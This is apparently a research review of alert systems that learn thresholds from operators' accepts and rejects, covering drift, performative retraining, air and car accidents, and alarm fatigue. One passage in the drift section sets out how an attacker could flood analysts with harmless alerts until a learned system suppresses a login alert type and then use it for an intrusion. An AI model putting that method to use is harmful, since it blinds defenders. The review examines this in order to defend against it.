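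An ordinary alert does not meet the condition, because a false alarm wastes only the time someone spends checking it. This makes $c$ equal to $C_{\text{false}}$, which is always above the limit. Issuing the alert and asking a person are the same action, so a single threshold is enough. Deferring to a person becomes a separate choice only when the system can do something more drastic by itself, such as blocking traffic or assigning a final priority.

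*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes L2DHF, or "learning to defer with human feedback", a system that learns when to send alerts to an analyst. A classifier first gives each alert a priority, such as critical, high, medium, low or normal. The system then looks for a matching alert among earlier ones that analysts have checked. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's priority. Otherwise, a reinforcement-learning component either accepts the classifier's priority or sends the alert to an analyst, and it learns from the analyst's answer whether deferring was worthwhile.

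The store saves analysts from answering the same question repeatedly, but it also preserves their mistakes. If an analyst marks an attack as low priority, later alerts that match it will get the same priority without anyone reviewing them. The proposal allows for removing old entries after the classifier has been retrained on them, but by then the classifier may have learned the same mistake.

Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on two public network traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. They report that it was 13–16% more accurate on critical alerts than the comparison systems on UNSW-NB15, and 60–67% more accurate on CICIDS2017. On CICIDS2017, it eliminated wrong priorities for critical alerts, reduced them by 98% for high-priority alerts, and reduced false positives by 52%. On UNSW-NB15, it sent 37% fewer alerts to analysts.

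Ndichu and colleagues put this study in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence, which covers limited or synthetic data and simplified simulations. They object that the analysts' feedback was simulated, that "AP accuracy" is not a standard measure, and that the systems used for comparison were undisclosed. The second objection may partly be a misunderstanding, because Ndichu and colleagues take "AP" to mean "average precision", a common measure of ranking, while Jalalvand and colleagues use it for "alert prioritisation". The first objection is more serious because L2DHF is meant to learn from people.

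Real analysts also get tired, but Mou and colleagues point out that most work on learning to defer assumes the expert's reliability never changes. A system built on that assumption could keep sending hard cases to an analyst at the end of a long shift, then learn from the answers as if the analyst were fresh.

### A live security service that closes alerts

AACT, which closes alerts by imitating analysts, had a much larger test at Sophos, a security company whose analysts monitor other organisations' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them.

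AACT's feedback comes from the analysts' ordinary work, in which they add an alert to an investigation if they think it may be a real threat and otherwise close it. For each new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Alerts count as similar if they are in the same category or involve the same user account, machine or other entity. AACT calculates the category rates both for each customer and across all customers, because a scan that is routine on one network may be a warning sign on another. A classifier uses these rates and a few facts about the alert to predict the chance that an analyst would investigate it. If that chance is below a threshold that Sophos chooses, AACT closes the alert.

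The threshold stays fixed, but the scores change with the analysts' behaviour. If analysts start investigating alerts about one user account, later alerts about that account score higher within minutes, even though nobody has retrained the classifier. This has the same effect on the analysts' queue as lowering the threshold for that account. When analysts close a run of alerts, similar alerts become less likely to appear.

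New kinds of alert are a weak point for AACT. If a category has no recent history with a customer, AACT records the category's investigation rate as zero, the same as for one that analysts always close. Other inputs, including the time since the category last appeared, can help the classifier tell the two apart. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a Bayesian prior would be more principled.

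Much of the benefit may come from simple counting. On a public dataset of simulated attacks, Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with a tally of how often each category of alert had been malicious. When both were set to remove 95% of the alerts, AACT missed 9% of the malicious ones and the tally missed 12%. The gap might be wider on real data, which is more varied. The public dataset has 93 categories of alert, while Sophos's has about 4,000.

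In the same comparison, the miss rate of a third system, DeepCase, depended on how unscored alerts were counted. DeepCase groups sequences of alerts and gives no score to those it cannot place. It missed 33% of malicious alerts if the unscored ones count as misses, and about 7% if they are left out of the calculation. The 7% figure is more accurate where analysts review all the unscored alerts, and the 33% figure where nobody does.

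To measure misses in live use, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. Each category makes up an equal share of the sample, so analysts check far more alerts from rare categories than they would in a random sample. Sophos also uses the sampled alerts as new training data but excludes the alerts that AACT closed, so the classifier does not learn from its own decisions. In one six-month dataset, this excluded 728,834 of about 1.2 million alerts.

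AACT missed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts that analysts would have investigated, which is below the 2% that security centres typically accept. In that six-month dataset, analysts investigated about 13% of all alerts. If the share was similar in live use, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts in six months, or about 31 a day across all customers. Some of those mistakes probably did little harm, since an investigation contains five alerts on average and the other alerts in the same investigation may have reached an analyst.

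These are the company's own figures, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Sophos. The audit also cannot reveal attacks that the analysts would have dismissed. Such mistakes are plausible because, as Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge, analysts who monitor many organisations often know little about each one's business. A better test would compare closed alerts with attacks discovered later, for example when a customer found stolen data.

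Even so, AACT has stronger evidence than the other systems here, because it ran on live alerts for months and people checked a sample of what it suppressed. Such evidence is rare. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 main studies of security alerts and found that only a few had tested a system in a working security centre.

### A feedback feature that Microsoft left switched off

Microsoft has built a way for a security product to learn from analysts' feedback, but has not turned it on. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the ranking method behind Queue Assistant, a feature of Microsoft Defender that tens of thousands of organisations use. Queue Assistant ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, by urgency. It does not suppress any, but analysts may never reach an incident far down a long queue.

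An incident's score is the sum of points for its components, such as the type of detector that raised an alert, the attack technique and whether the incident affects an important machine. With the feedback feature on, an analyst could ask to see incidents with a given component more or less often. Each request would multiply or divide that component's points by about 1.12. Six requests in the same direction would double or halve them, and further requests would have no effect.

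Suppose an incident scores 60 points, 30 of them from one detector. After six negative requests, the detector would contribute 15 points and the incident would score 45. The incident would move down the queue, but further complaints about that detector could not lower its score any more. By contrast, the step rule can keep raising a threshold for as long as operators reject alerts.

Freitas and colleagues say that they tested this feature in the background software, but all their main results are for the version without it, which uses the same weights for every customer. They compared that version's rankings with those of security experts at 1,000 organisations. On average, 92.8% of the ten incidents it ranked highest were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% for a ranking by severity. These results show that the ranking works well without feedback, but not whether feedback would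 improve it.

Freitas and colleagues report that analysts kept Queue Assistant's order in 97.4% of about 354,000 sessions. They acknowledge that incidents at the top of a list get more views partly because of their position. A system that treated each view as approval would therefore learn partly from its own ranking. Explicit requests about a component avoid some of this bias, but analysts can still comment only on incidents they have looked at.

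### The trials compared

The table compares the five systems. "Misses" are dangers that the system suppressed or ranked too low. For SmartCDS, they are reminders that would have led to a vaccination.

| System | Feedback used | What adapts | Setting | Length of trial | Were misses measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCDS | Whether clinicians respond to reminders | Classifier and cutoff, daily | Live appointments at a New York hospital system | Six weeks, three with suppression on | No, only total vaccine orders |
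| ALAC | Analyst's verdict on each alert | Classification rules, when accuracy falls | Replay of labelled alerts | Five weeks of simulated and one month of real traffic | Yes, against the labels |
| L2DHF | Simulated corrections to priorities | When to ask an analyst | Two public datasets | No live trial | Yes, as wrong priorities in the test data |
| AACT | Whether analysts investigate or close alerts | Scores, within minutes | Live alerts at Sophos | Six months | Estimated from a sample that analysts checked |
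| Queue Assistant's feedback feature | Requests to see a component more or less often | Points for that component, within limits | Background software only | No live trial reported | No |

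## How can a learned threshold drift until real dangers go unannounced?

The longest live trial in the previous section lasted six months, which is a short time in which to notice drift. Drift is the gradual movement of a learned threshold away from the setting that best balances misses and false alarms. It can happen because operators' responses move the threshold, the threshold determines which alerts they see next, and those alerts affect their later responses.

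### Two busy weeks on one ward

Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts of one type each week, and half of them are true. Staff accept 90% of the true alerts and reject all the false ones, so the acceptance rate is 45%. The system suppresses any alert type whose acceptance rate over the past four weeks is below 40%.

Then the ward runs short of nurses. Precision stays at 50%, but hurried staff accept only 60% of the true alerts, so the weekly acceptance rate falls to 30%. The four-week average drops to 41% after one such week and 37.5% after two, at which point the system suppresses the alert type even though it is as accurate as before.

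Even the overloaded staff were acting on 30 true alerts a week. Now 50 dangers a week go unannounced. Once staffing is back to normal, the nurses would accept 45% of these alerts again, but they no longer receive any, so the average acceptance rate cannot recover. The ward's statistics still look better. If its other alerts have an acceptance rate of 50%, losing this type raises the overall rate and reduces the number of alerts.

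A step rule allows the threshold to recover more easily, because some alerts continue and accepts can bring it back down. But the rule makes things worse while the overload lasts. The table shows the example detector from earlier sections (10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous) with a target acceptance rate of 40%.

| | Normal staffing | Overload, threshold not yet moved | Overload, threshold settled |
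|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 160 | 160 | 84 |
| Precision | 44% | 44% | 67% |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| Dangers caught | 71 | 71 | 56 |
| Dangers staff act on | 64 | 43 | 34 |

Staff used to act on 64 dangers. They stop acting on 21 of them because of the overload alone, and on nine more because the threshold moves. By the end, the acceptance rate is back on target, but staff are acting on about half as many dangers as before.

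The higher threshold could still be worthwhile if fewer alerts made staff more attentive. They would have to accept 76% of true alerts instead of 60% to make up for the extra misses. That is plausible if the alerts themselves cause the overload, as the results of Ancker and colleagues suggest they can, but much less so if the cause is a shortage of nurses.

The threshold may also fall more slowly than it rose. When it is higher, the system gets about half as many responses per week, so it has fewer chances to correct the threshold.

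### What starts the drift

Tiredness is the best documented source of drift, although the evidence comes from outside alerting systems. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also analysed a set of image labels and found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

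In the mammography study, late-morning readers unexpectedly raised more false alarms. Operators who tired in the same way would accept more false alerts and push a learned threshold down, so fatigue may not always lead to extra rejects. In security centres it sometimes does. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope with a stream of poor alerts by writing blanket suppression rules or skimming for the highest severity ratings. They also warn that models trained on labels from tired analysts can learn the analysts' biases.

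Staff turnover can cause drift without anyone changing their behaviour. If regular nurses on the ward above accept 90% of true alerts and agency nurses accept 60%, the acceptance rate falls below the 40% floor once agency nurses handle more than a third of the alerts. There is no direct evidence on how often this happens with learned thresholds, and the nearest work is theoretical. Dang and colleagues prove that a system can learn which expert to consult while experts come and go and their reliability changes. Under their assumptions, the system's regret over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the regret per case shrinks. The proof assumes that the system learns whether the consulted expert was right, but an alarm gets no such feedback.

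When the base rate changes, by contrast, a shift in the threshold may be correct. If a danger becomes rarer, a larger share of alerts are false, staff correctly reject more of them, and a higher threshold saves work. The higher threshold becomes a problem when the danger returns. After a summer of rejected alerts, a flu alarm starts the winter with a high threshold, so it issues few alerts from which to learn that flu has become more common.

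*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives some evidence on how changing conditions affect a model, though not on learned thresholds. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Performance worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022. Over the six years, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.875 without updates and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months was no better. Updating helped, but this was a simulation, so no doctor acted on the predictions and the model didn't influence the new records.

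An attacker can also cause drift on purpose. Suppose analysts have accepted 30 of the last 60 alerts about a certain kind of login, and the system suppresses any kind of alert with an acceptance rate below 10%. An attacker who triggers 241 harmless alerts of that kind brings the rate below the cutoff. At 20 a day, this takes less than two weeks, and the analysts are right to reject every one. The attacker can then use the same kind of login for the intrusion, and the system will suppress the alert.

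There is no documented case of an attacker shifting a learned threshold by teaching analysts to reject alerts. Ndichu and colleagues do warn that feeding analysts' decisions back into detection could create "attacker-controlled blind spots", and they found few tests of any kind against an attacker who adapts. One exception is a test of R-CAID, which detects attacks from records of a computer's activity. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 to 0.94 when researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. That experiment tested whether attackers could disguise an intrusion. Teaching analysts to reject the alert would work even against a detector that no disguise could fool.

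### Retraining on records that the system has changed

Retraining is the usual remedy when conditions change, but an alarm that works can bias the data used to retrain it. When clinicians act on a warning and save a patient, the records contain dangerous signs followed by survival. A model trained on enough such records learns to underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict deaths. They then ran it on the next period, changed the outcome from death to survival for a share of the patients it had correctly flagged, retrained it, and repeated the process. Each time, they set the threshold to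 catch 90% of deaths.

Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 for every 1,000 patients who survived. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two rounds. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), in the version of the study published in a medical journal, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

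Part of this loss may come from the simulation's other assumption, that 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive died instead because staff neglected them after the model rated them safe. If about 10% of patients die, these added deaths are nearly as numerous as the saved lives.

The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. In the simulated hospital, this would show up mainly as extra false alarms, because the researchers kept resetting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. A hospital that left the threshold alone would probably get fewer alerts and miss more deaths.

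Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients had been treated because of a prediction, and they tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither correction fully restored specificity. They also found that one model can damage the data for another. When half of the correct warnings from a kidney-injury model prevented the injury, a later model for predicting deaths had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. Its area under the ROC curve fell less, from 0.86 to 0.83, so anyone monitoring only that measure would have seen little of the damage.

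A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If the doctor believes it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct in the record. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays. The false positive rate started at 20% and kept climbing over 50 updates, while the area under the ROC curve stayed stable.

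The rate climbed even though the researchers reset the threshold after every update to hold the rate at 20%. They had to measure it on the accumulated records, which by then contained deaths the model had caused, and the rate on clean test data was much higher. An acceptance target has the same weakness when operators' responses are inaccurate.

Updating the model with one small step based only on the latest batch of data, the method most like a step rule, increased false positives the most. Refitting the model on all available data, including the original records, was among the best methods. The false positive rate also grew more slowly when simulated doctors relied on their own judgement instead of the model for some patients.

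Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and it errs towards too many alarms. An alarm that learns from accepts and rejects could drift either way. It will issue more alerts if operators accept them without checking, but the extra false alarms will at least be visible. If operators reject alerts without checking, it will issue fewer, and they won't see the ones it wrongly withholds.

The best correction in these simulations was to discard every case the model had flagged. This would not work for an alarm that learns only from accepts and rejects, because only flagged cases have labels.

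A long series of updates can also do harm even when each one seems acceptable. Researchers call this slow decline "bio-creep", according to *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a test to block updates that only appear to be improvements. If the system caught 1% fewer dangers after each monthly update, no single month's figures would look alarming, but after a year it would catch 11% fewer.

### Can a system allow for tired experts?

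Some recent learning-to-defer systems try to track the reliability of the people they send cases to. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) gives the model a running measure of the person's workload. The model learns to make as many correct decisions as possible while keeping the share of cases it sends within set limits.

Mou and colleagues, who use the expert's recent results instead, tested their method on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. Their system raised the combined accuracy of model and expert by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a standard method that ignores time. When they replayed the 200 answers each real person had given, the gains were similar, from 0.8 to 3.8 points, and statistically clear for two of the three people.

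The researchers also simulated a radiologist reading chest X-rays over a working week. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but they had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue so that differences between the methods would show.

Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. In the image test, withholding all feedback on whether the expert was right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. This suggests that a hospital that knows its staff reject more true alerts late in a shift could allow for that without checking whether each response was right, though it would still need training data that show when staff were right. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

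The system can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends. If it estimates that someone is tired and stops sending cases, it cannot detect when that person has recovered, just as the ward's system could not detect that staffing was back to normal. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They did not test their method with working clinicians.

### A quiet day or a badly set threshold?

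People who tune alerts by hand can create a similar loop. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes several years of work at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that monitors up to five million data points a day, including counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and data errors.

Delphi first tried flagging values far from the recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and reviewers gave up on them and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in data the screen did not show first.

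Joshi and colleagues explain that people adjust alert settings to match what reviewers expect to see, so the alerts often catch only the kinds of anomaly that reviewers already know about. Other kinds go undetected, and nobody complains about the missing alerts. A system that learned from accepts and rejects would make the same adjustment automatically.

The reviewers also could not tell whether a run of dull alerts meant that nothing unusual was happening or that the threshold was wrong, because both looked the same on the screen. This uncertainty made them less willing to keep checking.

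Delphi dropped the threshold and instead ranked data points by how far they departed from expectations. A ranked list always has something at the top, so reviewers can judge from the first few items whether the day is calm and decide when to stop. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers worked 54 times as fast as before. But they had largely fallen back on manual browsing under the earlier system, so the figure is weak evidence of how ranking compares with well-tuned alerts. The account of what went wrong with tuning is credible, but it comes from interviews and the team's experience with a handful of reviewers, and it does not include a measurement of how many anomalies the tuned alerts missed.

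### Two accidents after engineers limited false alarms

Two fatal accidents show the risk of reducing false alarms. In both cases, engineers made the change deliberately, rather than a system learning it from operators' responses.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into high ground about three miles from the airport on Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* (2000). The airport's radar had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low, but it was inhibited across almost all of Guam's airspace.

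Settings prepared in March 1993 restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that this change was intentional, made to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. The ring makes up less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and the aircraft crashed far inside the ring's inner edge.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the inhibited warning as a contributing factor, along with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) failure to manage the warning system adequately. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the inhibition to concerns about reliability.

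The second accident took place in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour as it approached her, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

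Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and lost her earlier path, so it did not predict a collision until about a second before impact. A feature called "action suppression" then held back any planned braking for one second while the car alerted its human operator. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres in that time. Uber's engineers had added the delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

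The delay made sense only if the operator was ready to take over. METRO Magazine reports that the NTSB found an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and its managers rarely checked how the remaining operators behaved.

In both cases the change fixed a real nuisance and depended on people to catch whatever the system no longer announced. Investigators could trace each change to a decision, and at Guam they could find the settings in a file from a particular month. A learned threshold might reach an equally dangerous setting through thousands of small steps that nobody chose. Unless the system logs those steps, investigators may not even be able to tell when the warning stopped working.

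### Which measurements reveal drift?

Several figures that hospitals and security teams routinely watch can improve while a threshold drifts too high. The table compares them with measurements that would reveal the drift.

| Measurement | What happens as the threshold drifts too high |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts | Falls, which looks like progress against alarm fatigue |
| Acceptance rate | Rises, or returns to its target |
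| Precision | Rises |
| Area under the ROC curve | Does not change, because the scores are the same |
| Share of past confirmed dangers that would still trigger an alert | Falls at once |
| Dangers per 10,000 cases without an alert | Rises, but takes time to measure |
| Total movement of the threshold since the last review | Grows at once, but may be justified |

The quickest check is to keep a file of past dangers and run it through the current settings every week. In the overloaded ward with the step rule, the share of those dangers that trigger an alert would fall from 71% to 56%. The check needs no new labels and no work from operators. It cannot reveal new kinds of danger, so it doesn't replace an audit sample.

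An audit should report missed dangers as a count, because a percentage hides the change. On the same ward, the share of silent cases that really are safe falls only from 99.7% to 99.6%, but the number of dangers per 10,000 silent cases rises from about 29 to 44.

A system can find the source of drift earlier by comparing acceptance rates within one alert type. If staff accept far fewer alerts at the end of a shift than at the start, and the patients are similar, fatigue or hurry is the likely reason. A drop that begins when agency nurses arrive suggests that turnover is the cause. If the risk scores of all cases shift, including those without alerts, the base rate or the mix of patients may have changed.

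Outcomes are harder to use, because when treatment prevents the predicted danger, a correct alarm looks false. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose accuracy never changed while its alerts led to more and more treatment. When the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity (the share of dangers caught) was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted those figures might raise the alarm's threshold even though the alarm was saving lives.

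The researchers correct for this by estimating how much harm the alerts prevent:

$$\text{true precision} = \text{share of alerted patients harmed} + \frac{\text{harms prevented per patient monitored}}{\text{share of patients with an alert}}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 20 of those 100 are harmed anyway. Precision appears to be 20%. If the alerts prevented another 15 harms, the true precision was (20 + 15)/100, or 35%. The number of prevented harms is hard to estimate because it requires good evidence on how well the treatment works for these patients.

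The share of silent cases that are safe needs no such correction if the model influences doctors only through its alerts. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the related approach of monitoring only untreated patients, since treatment has not altered their outcomes.

An unexpected improvement in a model's predictions can also be a warning. Adam and colleagues suggest comparing the share of bad outcomes the model predicted before its launch with the share it predicted afterward. If that share jumps once doctors start using the model, the predictions may be causing some of the outcomes.

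## How do operators respond when an alarm's error rate changes?

When a learned threshold drifts, the alarm's mix of false alarms and misses changes, and operators may respond differently both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Most of the evidence comes from studies of alarms with fixed thresholds, in which researchers give some people a more accurate alarm than others.

### Crying wolf and response matching

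The "cry wolf" effect is a tendency to respond late, or not at all, to an alarm that has often been false. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing a second task. For every ten-point rise in precision, the share of alerts that people acted on without checking rose by about seven points.

Some people respond to about the same share of alerts as are true, which psychologists call probability matching. Others respond to every alert or to none. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues that Schuler reviews, just under 10% of participants either ignored every alert from an alarm that was right 25% of the time or responded to every alert from one that was right 75% of the time.

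Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. If 70% of alerts are true and both errors are equally bad, responding to every alert is right 70% of the time, while matching, which means responding to a random 70% of alerts, is right only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The loss is much larger when dangers are rare, as the example detector from earlier sections shows.

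| Threshold | Precision | Dangers acted on, responding to every alert | Dangers acted on, matching at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 42% | 73 | 31 |
| As in the example | 15% | 90 | 14 |
| Lower | 6% | 97 | 6 |

Raising the threshold would help operators who match their acceptance rate to the alarm's precision (the share of alerts that are true) and harm those who respond to every alert. The acceptance rate doesn't show which operators are matching, because an operator who accepts that share of alerts at random has the same rate as one who accepts every true alert and rejects every false one.

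People are less likely to match their response rate to an alarm's precision, or to ignore its alerts, when they can check an alert before deciding. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When precision was low, participants ignored many alerts if they had no way to check them, but far fewer if they could look at the underlying data, even when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alerts again when a second task they were doing at the same time became more demanding. This suggests that hospital staff could show a cry-wolf effect on a busy day that they would not show on a calm one.

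### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alert less informative, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 30-second trials.

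One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One alarm's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds), but their tracking suffered because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms slowed responses to true alerts to 1.69 seconds and also harmed tracking. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm tracked worse than students with no alarm, even before any alert had sounded. They were evidently watching the gauge during silences, although this alarm never missed a failure.

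The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so some of those early looks may have been preparation for a very likely alert. The groups were also small. However, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues) tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights, and Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms in that experiment also drew attention towards the raw data. One possible explanation is that false alarms damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses.

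Misses can be more harmful than false alarms. In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), also in Schuler's review, student pilots did better with an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each error. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people reacted more sharply to misses than to false alarms. Blind compliance, meaning acting on an alert without checking it, fell by about 25% when precision dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance, meaning trusting the alarm's silence without checking, fell by as much when the share of silences that were safe dropped only from 98% to 93%.

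If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, a learned threshold that removes them will affect both. Operators will probably take the remaining alerts more seriously, which is the aim. But they may also watch less closely while the alarm is silent, even though it now misses more dangers.

### Air traffic controllers and nurses

The cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make operators less responsive, does not always appear on the job. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers at five American centres that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more cases in which aircraft came too close.

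Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing on their own screens. This makes the cry-wolf effect less likely, but it would also give misleading data to a system that learned from responses. If a controller had already turned an aircraft, a true alert might get no further response and look unnecessary in the log.

Comparing five centres can reveal only a fairly strong effect, and a false-alert rate of 47% is low compared with some systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. Controllers who tolerate a 47% false-alert rate may not tolerate one that high.

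Hospital monitors also produce very few useful alarms. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, researchers who filmed 551 hours of care in a children's hospital recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes. Alarm fatigue may not fully explain this delay, because the nurses were selective. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports a response time of 1.2 minutes for alarms about lethal heart rhythms. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a shift, so a response that took five minutes at the start would take about 13 minutes seven hours later.

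An earlier video study from a children's hospital, *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), found that responses were slower after more alarms that needed no action. The later study suggested that long-term exposure may matter more than the number of recent alarms. If so, nurses on a ward that cut its false alarms might not respond faster for some time.

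A low response rate can also be reasonable. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) recorded almost 6,000 critical alarms from ten newborns in private rooms. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. Yet most nurses on the unit said in a questionnaire that critical alarms were clinically relevant.

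Nurses could see each alarm on a handheld device and decide whether to go. They were more likely to respond to slow-heartbeat alarms than to low-oxygen alarms, and less likely to respond to ventilator alarms than to either. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within about 10 seconds, before most nurses could reach the room. A system that counted every unanswered alarm as a reject would treat a sensible decision to wait as evidence of a false alarm.

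### How quickly do people adjust?

Schuler studied how behaviour changes as people get to know an alarm by having 125 students act as drone operators. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while an alarm indicated whether a threat was present, which they could check by switching to a second screen. Each of five groups had a different alarm, whose error rates stayed the same for all 100 trials. After each trial, the students learned whether they had been right.

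| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts ignored without checking, precision 18% | 8% | 36% |
| Alerts acted on without checking, precision 67% | 34% | 54% |
| Silences trusted without checking, 96% safe | 47% | 66% |
| Silences trusted without checking, 75% safe | 29% | 40% |

Operators made most of the adjustment in the first half of the session. Average trust ratings barely moved during the session, possibly because individual changes cancelled out. A survey of how much staff trust an alarm could therefore miss a change in how they use it.

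Reliance on silence rose in all five groups, including the one in which a threat was present during a quarter of silences. Checking lost the students an average of about four points on the joystick task, while a correct decision about a threat earned at most five. With a threat present in 25% of silences, checking one gained at most 1.25 points on average, which was less than it lost. The students had learned what the scoring rewarded, which is not necessarily complacency. A nurse under pressure to finish other work could learn the same habit even though missing a danger does much more harm.

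In two experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, which Schuler also reviews, participants classified vessels with help from software whose accuracy either stayed at 75% or switched between 55% and 95% during the session. People who started with the software at 55% used it only slightly more when it improved, while those who started with it at 95% cut back more sharply when it got worse. In a later experiment, where accuracy stayed at 60% or 90%, participants used the software too little at first and adjusted slowly.

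A threshold that made an alarm worse for a few weeks could therefore reduce operators' compliance even after the fault was corrected. But the participants had no second task, and the vessel software always gave them an answer. Operators get much less evidence of the errors an alarm makes while it is silent.

### What happens when the alarm goes quiet?

If the example detector's threshold moves from the original setting to the higher one, operators will notice the drop in alerts long before they notice the extra misses, as the earlier example of a nurse with 100 cases a week showed. Among cases where the alarm stays silent, the share that are dangerous rises from about 1 in 940 to about 1 in 360. The share that are safe falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%, a tiny change compared with the five-point drop that made Gérard and Manzey's participants more careful.

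Suppose that nurse heard about every miss and concluded that the alarm had changed if there were six or more in half a year. The nurse would have a 5% chance of suspecting a change that hadn't happened and a 70% chance of detecting the real one. Few nurses hear about every miss, so in practice the change could go unnoticed for much longer.

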